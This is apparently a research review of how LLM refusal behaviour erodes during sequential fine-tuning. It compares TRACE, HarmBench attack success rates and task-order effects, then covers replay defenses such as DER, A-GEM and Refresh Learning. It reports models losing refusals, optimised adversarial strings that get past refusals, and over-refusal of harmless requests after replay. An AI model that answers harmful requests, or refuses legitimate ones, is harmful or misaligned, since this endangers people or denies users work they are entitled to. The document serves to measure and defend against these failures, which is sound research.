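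The conclusion also does not extend to Vicuna and Baichuan2, which went through the same training, because nobody compared their safety before and after. Even for Llama-2-7B-Chat, the result conflicts with that of Qi and colleagues, who found in the same year that ordinary instruction data made the model less safe. TRACE is evidence that some safe behaviour survived on one type of request, but it is weaker evidence that sequential training is harmless.

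### Training on reasoning as well as answers

Wang and colleagues also tested a way to reduce the damage. The Llama-2 models' reasoning, as measured by BBH, improved after ScienceQA and declined after the other tasks. ScienceQA's reference answers explain how to reach the answer, while those for the two arithmetic tasks are only numbers. This suggested that training a model on explanations might preserve its ability to reason.

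Their method, reasoning-augmented continual learning (RCL), adds an explanation to every training example. Experts wrote a prompt for each task and annotated three examples. GPT-4 used these to write the reasoning for the remaining examples, and the researchers checked its conclusions against the known answers. They also inspected a sample of 100 and approved 94%. They then fine-tuned the model on each task in turn as before, but asked it to give its reasoning before its answer, except in code completion, where the answer came first.

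With 500 training examples per task, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 46.6 with RCL and 23.0 without it. Full fine-tuning on ten times as much data reached 48.7. The 23.6-point gain with RCL probably overstates its benefit, because Wang and colleagues report in their appendix that the model reached 39.1 on the same 500 examples, without any explanations, when it made five passes through every task. The model still forgot earlier tasks with RCL, and its backward transfer of −13.5 was worse than the −8.3 for full fine-tuning on all the data.

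RCL's clearest advantage was on general reasoning. Its GSM8K score was 12.7 points higher than that of full fine-tuning and 13.2 points higher than that of replay. *Analytic Subspace Routing* (Tong, Pan and colleagues, 2025) gives this some support. It used versions of TRACE's datasets with added reasoning, and its unprotected model, also Llama-2-7B-Chat, fell from 27.1 to 14.0 on GSM8K. The drop in the original experiment was much larger, to 3.5. Task order also mattered less, with final scores of 47.6 and 45.1 in the two orders, compared with 48.7 and 32.9 for Wang and colleagues. If every task asks for reasoning, the expected answers differ less in form from one task to the next. But the two experiments may have differed in other ways, so the added reasoning may not explain all of the improvement.

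For instruction following, Wang and colleagues report gains of 8 percentage points over full fine-tuning and 5 over replay. These are differences in how often the trained model beat the starting model (the replay row adds up to 101% because of rounding):

| Training | Won | Tied | Lost | Won minus lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 12% | 30% | 58% | −46 |
| Replay | 15% | 31% | 55% | −40 |
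| RCL | 20% | 30% | 50% | −30 |

RCL reduced the damage, but the model still lost to its starting version two and a half times as often as it won. Some of the improvement may come from lighter training, since Wang and colleagues expected RCL's smaller datasets and fewer training steps to protect the model's existing abilities. They did not report how many examples per task the other two models in this comparison were trained on. If those models were trained on the full 5,000, the gains can't be attributed to the reasoning alone.

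Wang and colleagues discuss RCL's effects under the heading of instruction following and safety but give results only for instruction following. There is no strong reason to expect a safety benefit, because the added explanations cover how to work through harmless tasks, and none covers why to refuse a request.

### What later studies measure on TRACE

Many later researchers have used TRACE's task sequence without its tests of the model's original behaviour. In their main experiments, Zhou and colleagues report only average accuracy and backward transfer. Their method, PS-LoRA, discourages updates that reverse the sign of earlier ones. Zhang, Li and colleagues report only the same two measures for SAE-FD, which discourages changes in the model's activations on stored examples from earlier tasks.

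Tong and colleagues train a separate adapter for each task and a router to choose between them. They repeat the six general-skill tests but do not test instruction following or safety. *Gated Integration of Low-Rank Adaptation for Continual Learning of Large Language Models* (2025) tests a method called GainLoRA on general abilities, including instruction following, as well as accuracy and forgetting. Many of the methods it compares weakened those abilities.

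None of these results includes a safety score. Four papers are a small sample, but they cover quite different methods and were written up to two and a half years after TRACE. Wang and colleagues found that safety barely changed, which may have encouraged later researchers to leave it out. Researchers who do measure safety tend to build their own sequences, as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado did.

The omission makes it hard to tell whether the most successful methods on TRACE would also protect refusals. Zhang, Li and colleagues report that SAE-FD has a backward transfer of −0.46 on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which is close to no forgetting. But the stored examples that SAE-FD uses to keep the model from changing all come from the eight tasks. The method might protect refusals indirectly, by limiting how much the model changes overall, or it might not protect them at all. Testing the finished model on a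 standard set of harmful requests would show whether it still refuses them.

Even the task scores are difficult to compare between papers. Zhang, Li and colleagues note that some of the published results in their comparison come from models that made one pass through each task instead of several. Their own tests also differ from the original ones in that they use 500 examples per task instead of 2,000, cut prompts off at 512 tokens (word fragments) although the average meeting transcript is 2,853 words long, and score the German task with ROUGE-L instead of SARI. SAE-FD finished at 22.5 on the German task, while Llama-2-7B-Chat scored 40.8 after full fine-tuning in the original experiment. That gap alone moves the eight-task average by 2.3 points, as much as SAE-FD's lead over the best earlier method in the comparison.

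## How much safety is lost when nothing protects it

In the two most detailed studies of unprotected sequential fine-tuning, every sequence left the model less safe, but by very different amounts. Fine-tuning Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same three harmless tasks raised its attack success rate by 14 percentage points in one order and by 46 in another.

Guo and colleagues trained their models in almost the same way as Ruellan and Benavides-Prado. Both groups used rank-16 LoRA adapters, 5,000 examples per task, three passes through the data and a peak learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁴. They used different models, tasks and safety scores, so disagreements between their results probably come from one of those three.

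### Five domains in a row

Guo and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medical exam questions, then legal reasoning, then programming, and later extended the sequence to finance and science. They ran it with five random seeds and scored every checkpoint with their composite of refusal, truthfulness and bias. The unprotected model's average scores were:

| After training on | Safety score | Points lost | Share of remaining score lost |
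|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 91.4 | | |
| Medicine | 78.3 | 13.1 | 14% |
| Law | 61.5 | 16.8 | 21% |
| Code | 43.6 | 17.9 | 29% |
| Finance | 32.7 | 10.9 | 25% |
| Science | 24.9 | 7.8 | 24% |

They call this compounding erosion, but "cumulative" is a better description, because the score fell after every task and never recovered. The drops grew over the first three tasks, which fits "compounding", but the last two drops were the smallest. The word also doesn't fit in the sense of compound interest, where each task would remove a fixed share of the remaining score, because that share doubled over the first three tasks and then settled at about a quarter.

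Even the early acceleration in safety loss is uncertain. The third loss is only 1.1 points larger than the second, while scores varied by about 2 points between seeds. The task also differs at each position in the sequence, so law and code may do more damage than medicine wherever they appear.

Guo and colleagues say the losses shrink at the end because the refusal rate approaches a floor of about 20% on HarmBench. They don't publish refusal rates for these checkpoints, so readers can't check this. If the model still refused 20% of requests at the end, its truthfulness and bias scores would have to add up to less than 55 out of 200, and most of the final damage would be in those two scores rather than in refusal.

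One row in the same table looks wrong. It gives the unprotected model's average score on the medical, legal and coding tests as 62.7 after each of the first three tasks, although after the first task the model had not yet trained on law or code. The row probably repeats the final score. This doesn't affect the safety figures, but it is a reason to replicate the results independently.

### Three tasks in every order

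Ruellan and Benavides-Prado trained Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on three tasks from TRACE: completing Python code, summarising German news and answering science questions. They ran all six possible orders and measured the attack success rate on 240 HarmBench requests after each task. Mistral started at 52.1% and Llama-3 at 5.8%.

| Order | Mistral, task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Llama-3, task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
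|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, German, science | 59.2 | 72.5 | 76.2 | 30.4 | 30.4 | 43.3 |
| Science, German, code | 65.4 | 72.9 | 57.9 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| German, code, science | 68.3 | 66.2 | 74.6 | 28.7 | 30.4 | 52.1 |
| Code, science, German | 59.2 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 30.4 | 34.6 | 33.8 |
| German, science, code | 68.3 | 75.8 | 67.1 | 28.7 | 38.8 | 24.6 |
| Science, code, German | 65.4 | 62.5 | 62.5 | 10.4 | 22.1 | 27.9 |
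| **Average** | **64.3** | **70.8** | **68.7** | **23.2** | **29.7** | **33.5** |

Each task appears twice in each position, so the averages separate the effect of position from the effect of particular tasks. The first task did the most damage, accounting for nearly three-quarters of Mistral's total increase and nearly two-thirds of Llama-3's. The second added about 6.5 points for both models, and the third added 4 points for Llama-3 and subtracted 2 for Mistral.

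This slowdown is the opposite of the early acceleration that Guo and colleagues report. In Llama-3, it can't be a ceiling effect, because the model still gave harmless responses to two-thirds of the requests at the end. On this evidence, developers should worry about the first round of fine-tuning at least as much as later ones.

The attack success rate also understates how many refusals the models lost, because a model that no longer refuses may still give an answer too vague or confused for the judge to count as harmful. On 60 harmful requests from OR-Bench, Mistral refused 72% before training and 15% afterwards, averaged over three of the orders. Llama-3's refusal rate fell from 97% to 64%.

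### Task order

Ung and colleagues found in 2024 that models forget safety tasks more easily than capability tasks. Their results also suggest that the loss depends on which task comes next. Accuracy at labelling toxic statements fell by 38 points when the model next trained on yes-or-no common-sense questions, but by only 4 to 7 points after either of two multiple-choice tasks. Accuracy on questions about social bias showed the opposite pattern, falling by 14 points after the yes-or-no task and by 43 to 47 points after the multiple-choice tasks.

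One possible reason is that a new task most damages behaviour whose answers look like its own. Toxicity labels have two values, like yes-or-no questions, while the bias questions offer several options. Ung and colleagues suggest that a shared format helps a model keep its earlier task. This pattern counts against their explanation, but six pairs of tasks are too few to settle it.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado always put safety training first and varied the order of the harmless tasks that followed. The last task had a large effect on the final attack success rate. Mistral's rate averaged 75% when science came last, 68% when German came last and 62.5% when code came last. Llama-3's averaged 48%, 31% and 22%. Science questions raised Llama-3's rate to only 10.4% when they came right after safety training, so their effect depended on the model's earlier training.

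Chance is unlikely to explain these gaps. Across three runs of one task order with different seeds, the standard deviation was 1.3 points for Mistral and 2.5 for Llama-3, far below the differences between orders. For Mistral, the ranking of last tasks also stayed the same with a second seed, although the gap between science and code narrowed from 13 points to 8.

In all four sequences that ended with code, the last task lowered the attack success rate by 2.5 to 15 points. Python training is unlikely to have taught the models to refuse. They may instead have started to answer harmful requests with code fragments or other useless text, which the judge would label harmless. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado have released the models' responses, so other researchers could check this explanation.

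Guo and colleagues found that task order had almost no effect. Across all six orders of medicine, law and code, unprotected Llama-2-7B-Chat finished with a composite score between 40.5 and 44.9. The two lowest unprotected scores in their table, 40.5 and 41.3, come from the orders that end in medicine, which contradicts their statement that sequences ending in code tend to finish slightly less safe.

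Refusal is only a third of the composite, so the composite's 4.4-point range could correspond to a 13.2-point range in the refusal rate if truthfulness and bias didn't vary with order. Attack success rates in the other study ranged over 18 points for Mistral and 32 for Llama-3, so the use of a composite probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies.

The choice of tasks is the other likely cause. Medicine, law and code are all in English, and two of the three consist mainly of answering questions. The sequence of code, German summaries and science questions changes language and answer format at every step. No experiment has run both sets of tasks on the same model with the same score, so this explanation is untested.

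Small differences between studies deserve little weight. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) reports surprisingly large variation in safety results after seemingly trivial changes to the fine-tuning procedure.

### Amount of data and number of rounds

A longer sequence usually means more training data, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. In one experiment that helps to separate them, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado split the 5,000 Python examples into three parts and trained on each in turn. The attack success rate rose by 17.5 points on Mistral and 22.9 on Llama-3, close to the average increases of 16.6 and 27.7 from three different tasks with 15,000 examples in total. Tripling the data and varying the tasks therefore added little on average.

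The same experiment can be compared with the first step of the sequences that began with code, which used 5,000 Python examples and the same number of weight updates in a single round. On Mistral, the rate rose by 7 points after one round and by 17.5 after three. On Llama-3, it rose by 24.6 and 22.9. Splitting the data into rounds appears to have made Mistral less safe but made little difference to Llama-3. Each split run used a single seed, so this is only weak evidence that the number of rounds matters independently of the data.

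In *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026) gave a model their own safety training, then fine-tuned it on different amounts of harmless data, from 1,000 to 10,000 Alpaca examples. A judge rated its responses to harmful requests from 1 to 5. Harmfulness changed little with the smallest amounts, rose fastest in the middle of the range and then levelled off. This suggests that a small fine-tuning job may be fairly safe, while a somewhat larger one is not. However, they tested only five sizes on one dataset, so the steepest rise may come at a different size in other models.

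*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning on even a very small dataset may not be safe. Fine-tuning all the weights of a Llama-3 instruction model on 100 harmless Alpaca examples raised its attack success rate to 75.4%. Two other versions answered no harmful requests before the same fine-tuning, but answered 85.7% and 59.6% of them afterwards. The models' scores on two non-safety skills fell much less.

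The number of examples is a poor measure of how much training changes a model. Repeating 100 examples many times can move the weights as far as showing the model thousands of examples once. The learning rate also matters. Ung and colleagues found that raising it on the second task made the model forget more of the first.

### The starting model

It is tempting to ask which model keeps its safety best, but the answer can change with the test. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado note that Llama-3 lost more safety than Mistral on HarmBench. On their other three sets of harmful requests, Mistral lost more:

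| Requests | Mistral before | After | Rise | Llama-3 before | After | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 52.1 | 68.7 | 16.6 | 5.8 | 33.5 | 27.7 |
| AdvBench | 35.8 | 66.3 | 30.5 | 1.2 | 12.8 | 11.6 |
| JailbreakBench | 41.0 | 73.5 | 32.5 | 3.0 | 25.3 | 22.3 |
| OR-Bench toxic | 43.1 | 75.8 | 32.7 | 4.1 | 28.6 | 24.5 |

Llama-3 still finished well below Mistral on every test. Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT did better than either. Its HarmBench rate started at 2.1% and averaged 8.5% after the same six sequences, with a worst case of 15.4%. Some models can therefore keep refusing fairly well after unprotected training, although nobody has established why Gemma did.

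Fine-tuning on a single harmless task gives similarly mixed results. In *Alleviating the Fear of Losing Alignment in LLM Fine-tuning* (2025), the share of harmful answers rose from 11.7% to 21.3% for a Mistral 7B model and from 2.4% to 4.7% for a Qwen 7B model. Both rates roughly doubled, but Mistral's rise was about four times as large in percentage points. Mistral's starting rate was less than a quarter of the HarmBench figure for Mistral above, so an attack success rate means little unless the test is also given.

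A model that starts with a lower rate of harmful answers than another can end with a higher one after further fine-tuning. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models safety training with DPO, then fine-tuned them on 10,000 harmless examples. Before that last step, Mistral answered 0.06% of AdvBench requests harmfully and Vicuna answered 7.6%. Afterwards, the rates were 75.4% for Mistral and 48.5% for Vicuna.

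Their explanation is that many models learn to refuse with a few stock sentences. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses to harmful requests in their sample opened with the same four words, "I cannot provide information". A fixed sentence is easy to learn because it hardly depends on the request, and they argue that it is easy to overwrite for the same reason. They tested this by teaching pretrained models to respond to harmful requests either with stock refusals or with explanations of why the particular request was harmful, then fine-tuning both versions on harmless data:

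| Pretrained model | Stock refusals, before | After | Explanations, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 41.9 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 60.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 23.9 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 70.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 49.3 | 74.8 | 28.8 | 58.7 |

The figures are percentages of AdvBench requests that drew harmful answers. The models that learned explanations finished safer in every case, but partly because they started safer. With explanations, the rise in harmful answers was 12 points smaller on Llama-3 and 3 points smaller on Mistral, but 4 points larger on Qwen. The effect was clearer when Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues fine-tuned the two Llama-3 versions on 7,473 maths problems. The refusal rate fell from 60.6% to 16.2% with stock refusals and from 67.7% to 34.2% with explanations.

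These models' safety training included only 1,000 harmful requests, and they started out much less safe than most released chatbots. The results are therefore better evidence of how the style of refusal affects retention than of how much safety a commercial model would lose.

### Why TRACE found mostly ties

GPT-4 judged many of the comparisons to be ties, and Wang and colleagues concluded from this that training on eight ordinary tasks leaves safety largely unaffected. This is hard to reconcile with the losses above, though the difference has several possible explanations.

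The tasks themselves are a poor explanation. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's experiment used code, science and German, which is TRACE's sequence with the other five tasks removed. Training on them in that order raised the attack success rate by 21.7 points on Mistral and 27.9 on Llama-3.

The missing tasks could still have hidden some damage, because two of them taught the models to reply with only a number, which is harmless whatever the request. But training on short answers doesn't reliably prevent a loss of safety. Alssum and colleagues found that fine-tuning on SST2, in which the model labels film reviews as positive or negative, made both Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B answer more harmful requests.

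Gentler training may have contributed. Wang and colleagues used a batch size of 128, so their LoRA models received roughly 1,600 weight updates over all eight tasks, compared with 2,808 in the three-task study. However, TRACE's training destroyed most of the fully fine-tuned models' arithmetic ability, and GPT-4's comparisons for those models were also mostly ties.

The choice of model could explain a smaller loss of safety, but probably not the absence of one. TRACE's safety test covered Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-2-13B-Chat. Qi and colleagues made the 7B model less safe by training it on ordinary instruction data, and its composite score fell sharply in the five-domain sequence. If Llama 2's rate of harmful answers rose only as much as Gemma's did, by 6.4 points, it would give about 11 more harmful answers to TRACE's 178 prompts, and ties would still be the most common verdict.

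TRACE's prompts asked only for hateful content, and models may keep refusing such requests more reliably than other harmful ones. The attack success rate rose on all four broader request sets in the table above, but Llama-3's rise ranged from 11.6 to 27.7 points, so the choice of prompts affects how much safety appears to be lost. None of these studies reports separate results for hate speech.

The scoring method is the most likely explanation, because it counts two harmless answers as a tie. On average, Llama-3 became almost six times as likely to give a harmful answer to a HarmBench request after training. Yet at least 60.7% of requests drew a harmless answer both before and after, a minimum that assumes no request drew a harmful answer both times. Most verdicts could therefore be ties despite a large loss of safety.

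The same could happen in Llama-3's worst sequence, where the final rate was 52.1%. If the requests that drew harmful answers before training still did after it, the original and trained models would give the same kind of answer to 53.7% of requests. Researchers could test this explanation by repeating TRACE's eight-task sequence and counting harmful answers to both the original 178 prompts and HarmBench.

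## Replaying safety examples during each update

Replay keeps a small set of safety examples, called a buffer, and trains the model on them again alongside each new task. The training loss then includes a term for safety, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. In the most thorough comparison of replay methods, replay cut the attack success rate after one round of harmless fine-tuning from 66.0% to less than 1%. There is less evidence for longer sequences of tasks, and the results are more mixed.

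The basic procedure is the same for every version of replay:

1. Test the starting model on harmful requests and on harmless requests that resemble them.
2. Collect harmful requests with good refusals, and harmless look-alikes with proper answers.
3. Choose the buffer's size. Most studies use between 1% and 10% of the number of task examples.
4. Train on the task and the buffer together.
5. Repeat the tests on the new checkpoint, then use the buffer again for the next task.

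Replaying safety examples takes little extra training. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado added 500 safety examples to the 5,000 training examples for each task, which raised the number of weight updates per task from 936 to 1,032.

### Four ways to use the buffer

The simplest method, plain mixing, shuffles the safety examples into the task data and trains on everything in the same way. If safety examples make up a share r of the training data, this is roughly equivalent to minimising

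L = L_task + λ L_safety, where λ = r / (1 − r)

At a share of 10%, λ is 0.11, so the safety loss has about a ninth of the weight of the task loss. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) found in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that a few hundred safety examples, 3% of the training data, made a LLaMA model substantially safer without much loss of general ability. Too many safety examples made it refuse harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. The study added safety during instruction tuning, though, which is slightly different from preserving safety that a model already has.

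Dark Experience Replay (DER) stores more than the text of each answer. Buzzega, Boschini and colleagues (2020), in *Dark Experience for General Continual Learning*, designed it for image classifiers. The buffer holds each input x with the logits z that the model gave for it at the time. In the version for safety, the safety-trained model computes the logits once, before the new task begins, and training then minimises

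L_DER = L_task + λ × average of ‖f_θ(x) − z‖² over the buffer

where f_θ(x) is the current model's logits for the same example. A written refusal gives the model one correct next token at each position. The logits give it a score for every token in the vocabulary, including other ways to begin a refusal. The penalty also grows as the model's outputs move away from the stored ones, so it pulls harder the more the model has changed.

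Storing logits takes far more space for a language model than for an image classifier with ten classes. Llama 2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so storing the logits for 250 refusals of 100 tokens each would take 800 million numbers, or 1.6 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, which is still manageable.

Average Gradient Episodic Memory (A-GEM) doesn't train on the buffer at all. At each step it computes two gradients, g_task from the new task and g_safe from a batch of safety examples. If their dot product is zero or positive, the update goes ahead unchanged. If it is negative, the update would raise the safety loss, so A-GEM removes the conflicting part:

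g_new = g_task − [(g_task · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] × g_safe

Suppose g_task is (2, −4) and g_safe is (1, 1). Their dot product is −2 and ‖g_safe‖² is 2, so the corrected gradient is (2, −4) + (1, 1) = (3, −3). This is orthogonal to g_safe, so a small step along it leaves the safety loss almost unchanged.

A-GEM's protection holds only for small steps and only for the batch of examples it drew. It also has no way to repair damage, because its correction stops the safety loss from rising but is not designed to lower it.

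A-GEM has a further weakness in long sequences of tasks. In *Efficient Lifelong Learning with A-GEM*, Chaudhry, Ranzato and colleagues (2018) simplified an earlier method, GEM, by replacing its separate constraint for each old task with a single constraint on the average loss over all old tasks, which is much faster to compute. If a developer put safety examples in the same buffer as examples from earlier tasks, an update could raise the safety loss as long as the other losses fell enough to compensate. Keeping a separate constraint for safety would avoid this.

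Refresh Learning adds a short unlearning step before each normal update. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *A Unified and General Framework for Continual Learning*, argued that methods focused on preserving old knowledge can fill a network with outdated detail, leaving less capacity for new tasks. Their method first moves the weights a little way *up* the loss:

θ ← θ + γ F⁻¹ ∇L + noise

and then trains on the same batch as usual. F is the Fisher information matrix, which estimates how sensitive the old task is to each weight, and γ is the unlearning rate. Multiplying by the inverse of F means that weights important to safety move little and unimportant ones move more. The noise follows the same pattern. Wang, Li and colleagues showed mathematically that the procedure favours flatter regions of the loss. In the safety version, each batch also includes examples from the buffer, so Refresh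 Learning is plain mixing with an extra step.

### One round of harmless fine-tuning

Alssum and colleagues compared DER, A-GEM and Refresh Learning with three methods that don't replay safety examples:

- Learning without Forgetting (LwF) runs the new task's own prompts through the safety-trained model and penalises the new model for producing different activations in its last hidden layer. It needs no safety data.
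- Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty of (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ_i,safe)² for each weight i. It uses safety data only to estimate F.
- MagMax, a merging method, combines the weight changes from safety training with those from the new task, then scales the result.

They trained a pre-trained Llama-2-7B on their 10,000 safety examples, then fine-tuned it on just one further task: 5,000 maths word problems from GSM8K, 5,000 film reviews from SST2, or 10,000 Python problems. All runs used LoRA adapters of rank 8 and made three passes through the data. The replay methods had 250 safety examples for maths and reviews and 500 for code, 5% of the task data in each case.

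The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three sets of harmful requests, and the score on the new task:

| Method | Maths: ASR | Solved | Reviews: ASR | Correct | Code: ASR | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 66.0 | 24.8 | 6.2 | 95.4 | 46.4 | 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 | 22.0 | 0.7 | 94.4 | 0.5 | 18.9 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 22.6 | 1.6 | 95.4 | 0.4 | 20.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | 22.0 | 0.2 | 87.3 | 0.0 | 20.1 |
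| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.9 |
| MagMax | 16.0 | 22.8 | 2.2 | 90.4 | 9.3 | 14.6 |
| EWC | 44.8 | 23.8 | 1.6 | 92.2 | 8.7 | 8.5 |

All three replay methods kept the attack success rate below 2% on every task. LwF came close to that without any safety data, but it had the lowest maths score. EWC's penalty seems to have been too weak for maths, where the model learned the task but lost most of its safety. It seems to have been too strong for code, where the model learned little.

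Replaying safety examples usually reduced performance on the new task only slightly. Models trained with DER solved 14 fewer of the 500 maths test problems (2.8 percentage points) than models trained without protection, and 3 fewer of the 164 code problems. A-GEM lost 2.2 points on maths. Alssum and colleagues report losses of less than 2 points for both methods, but the maths losses were larger than that. Refresh Learning had the lowest attack success rates but lost 8.1 points on film reviews, an easy task.

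The table is good evidence that replay works, but only weak evidence about which kind works best, because the three replay methods' attack success rates differ by at most 1.4 points on any task and the results include no measure of variation between runs. The comparison on harmless data also leaves out plain mixing, so it can't show whether stored logits, gradient projection or unlearning adds anything to training on the same 250 examples.

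The main limitation is that the model was trained on only one task after safety training, not a series of them. The setting was also unusually favourable, because the replayed examples came from the same dataset used for safety training one step earlier.

### When the task data include harmful examples

Alssum and colleagues then replaced 10% of each task's data with requests and harmful answers from BeaverTails, a public safety dataset, keeping the total number of examples the same. They dropped EWC, MagMax and Refresh Learning and added three methods designed for safety. SafeInstr, proposed by Bianchi and colleagues, simply mixes safety examples into the task data. Lisa alternates between training on safety data and training on task data. SafeLoRA adjusts the adapter after training by projecting its updates onto directions associated with safety.

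| Method | Maths: ASR | Solved | Reviews: ASR | Correct | Code: ASR | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 76.7 | 22.4 | 78.3 | 94.5 | 86.9 | 20.1 |
| SafeInstr | 5.8 | 21.4 | 6.4 | 94.7 | 7.2 | 19.5 |
| DER | 2.3 | 20.8 | 5.9 | 94.3 | 1.7 | 19.5 |
| Lisa | 1.8 | 20.0 | 6.6 | 95.1 | 1.2 | 17.1 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 20.4 | 2.1 | 94.5 | 4.3 | 18.3 |
| A-GEM | 16.6 | 20.6 | 15.0 | 94.6 | 6.8 | 17.7 |
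| SafeLoRA | 24.4 | 23.0 | 72.4 | 94.7 | 35.5 | 18.3 |

Plain mixing accounted for most of the safety gain. On maths, it lowered the attack success rate by 70.9 points, and DER lowered it by a further 3.5. DER's advantage over plain mixing was larger on code and only half a point on film reviews. Lisa was about as safe as DER but scored lower on the maths and code tasks.

A-GEM did much worse on harmful data than on harmless data. Harmful examples train the model to do the opposite of what the safety examples in the buffer train it to do, so the two gradients constantly conflict. The projection removes the conflict with one batch of safety examples at a time, but the rest of the harmful gradient still changes the model, and nothing in the method reduces the safety loss afterwards.

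LwF's good results here are doubtful. Its three attack success rates and two of its three task scores are identical to its results on harmless data, while every other method's results changed. Runs on different data would rarely match so closely, so one set of figures may have replaced the other by mistake.

If so, LwF may have begun to fail earlier than the table suggests. When Alssum and colleagues increased the harmful share of the maths data to 20%, LwF's attack success rate jumped from 2.7% to 55.6%, and at 30% it reached 59.9%. At the same shares, DER's rate rose only from 2.3% to 3.5% and then 4.8%, and Lisa's from 1.8% to 3.9% and then 7.1%. LwF has no examples of good refusals, so it depends entirely on what the task data contain.

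DER also worked on two other models. On maths, it cut the attack success rate from 83.7% to 7.1% for Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% for Gemma-2B. Mistral solved 48.2% of the problems with DER, compared with 49.8% without protection. It solved only 36.6% with LwF, and its attack success rate with Lisa was 19.5%. Alssum and colleagues don't say whether the data in these runs included harmful examples.

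### Buffer size and over-refusal

A buffer of 50 safety examples, 1% of the task data, was enough for one update. With 10% harmful data in the maths task, DER's attack success rate was 3.5% with 50 safety examples, 2.4% with 150 and 2.3% with 250. Lisa's was 3.1%, 1.6% and 1.8%. Task scores changed little as the buffer grew, and in no clear direction.

The price of replay appeared in over-refusal. These are the shares of harmless requests that the models refused, averaged over XSTest and two sets from OR-Bench, after training on data that were 10% harmful:

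| Method | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unprotected | 1.3 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| LwF | 3.0 | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| DER | 14.4 | 8.9 | 16.1 |
| Lisa | 18.0 | 8.5 | 23.5 |

On maths, DER refused 14.4% of harmless requests, compared with 1.3% for the unprotected model. These refusals are a real problem for users, but the difference between the two rates is larger than the effect of replay. The unprotected model answered 76.7% of harmful requests, so it refused few requests of either kind. A better baseline would be the safety-trained model before it saw the task, but the results don't include its refusal rate. Some of the 14.4% may be caution that the model already had and DER preserved.

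The buffer's contents may explain some of the rest. The safety training used equal numbers of harmful requests and harmless look-alikes, but Alssum and colleagues describe the buffer as holding unsafe prompts with refusals. If it held nothing else, replay reinforced refusing harmful requests but not answering harmless ones. They measured over-refusal only in the runs with harmful data, and only for the methods in the table. Refresh Learning's attack success rate of zero on code could therefore come from a model that can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, or from one that refuses almost anything suspicious.

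### Safety examples across several tasks

The closest test of plain mixing over a long sequence is a baseline that Guo and colleagues call Safety Interleaving. They mixed safety data from BeaverTails, at a 10% share, into each of the five domains in their sequence. The scores are their composite of refusal, truthfulness and bias on Llama-2-7B-Chat, which started at 91.4:

| After training on | Unprotected | Safety Interleaving | Points lost with interleaving |
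|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 78.3 | 82.5 | 8.9 |
| Law | 61.5 | 73.8 | 8.7 |
| Code | 43.6 | 64.8 | 9.0 |
| Finance | 32.7 | 57.2 | 7.6 |
| Science | 24.9 | 50.9 | 6.3 |

Interleaving safety examples slowed the decline in safety, but the loss continued at every step. Over five tasks, the model's safety score fell 40.5 points, compared with 66.5 for the unprotected model. Interleaving reduced task performance only slightly, with an average domain score of 60.9 after three domains, compared with 62.7 without it. Mistral-7B-Instruct showed much the same pattern. Its safety score fell from 88.7 to 61.2 after three domains with interleaving, and to 39.2 without it.

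Guo and colleagues also attacked the final Llama 2 models with strings of characters optimised to get past refusals. Under this attack, the interleaved model refused 49.3% of harmful requests, compared with 31.2% for the unprotected model.

Comparing these results with DER's 0.5% doesn't show that replay works for one update but fails over five, because refusal makes up only a third of the composite score. A score of 50.9 means that the three parts add up to 152.7 out of 300, which is consistent with any refusal rate from 0% to 100%. Even after the first domain, when the score was 82.5, the refusal rate could have been anywhere from 47.5% to 100%. BeaverTails examples mainly teach a model how to respond to harmful requests, so replaying them might preserve refusals but do little for truthfulness.

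The studies also differ in their safety data, starting models and learning rates. Safety Interleaving used twice the share of safety examples that Alssum and colleagues used, which makes its poorer result more surprising, but its examples may have been of lower quality.

Results for DER are more encouraging in a three-task experiment by Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, which measured attack success rates and reused the same 500 safety examples in every task. DER left Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an average rate of 4.9%, compared with 5.8% at the start and 38.3% after unprotected training in the same task orders. Mistral finished at 46.7%, slightly below its high starting rate of 52.1%. DER therefore kept both models close to their starting behaviour over three tasks, even though Mistral's was already unsafe. Nobody has yet run the methods in the table of harmless results, such as A-GEM and Refresh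 Learning, through a longer sequence with refusal reported separately.

### Generating safety examples from the model

Replay needs safety examples, and developers rarely publish the ones they used. Fang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *GR-SAP*, tried to recover a substitute from the model itself. Their method relies on the tendency of language models to reproduce material resembling their training data. It has four steps:

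1. Tell the model that it has refused a specific request about a topic, such as theft or self-harm, and ask it to repeat the request. The researchers also write the start of the model's reply, so that it continues by writing out a request. They did this 512 times for each of 38 topics.
2. Remove requests that are unusually predictable or garbled, near-duplicates, and requests that have little to do with the topic.
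3. Give the remaining requests to the model and collect its answers. A separate judge model, WildGuard, flags the unsafe ones. The original model then writes a refusal to replace each unsafe answer.
4. Mix the results into the new task's data, at a share of 10%. Where there are enough of them, half of the safety examples are ones with corrected answers.

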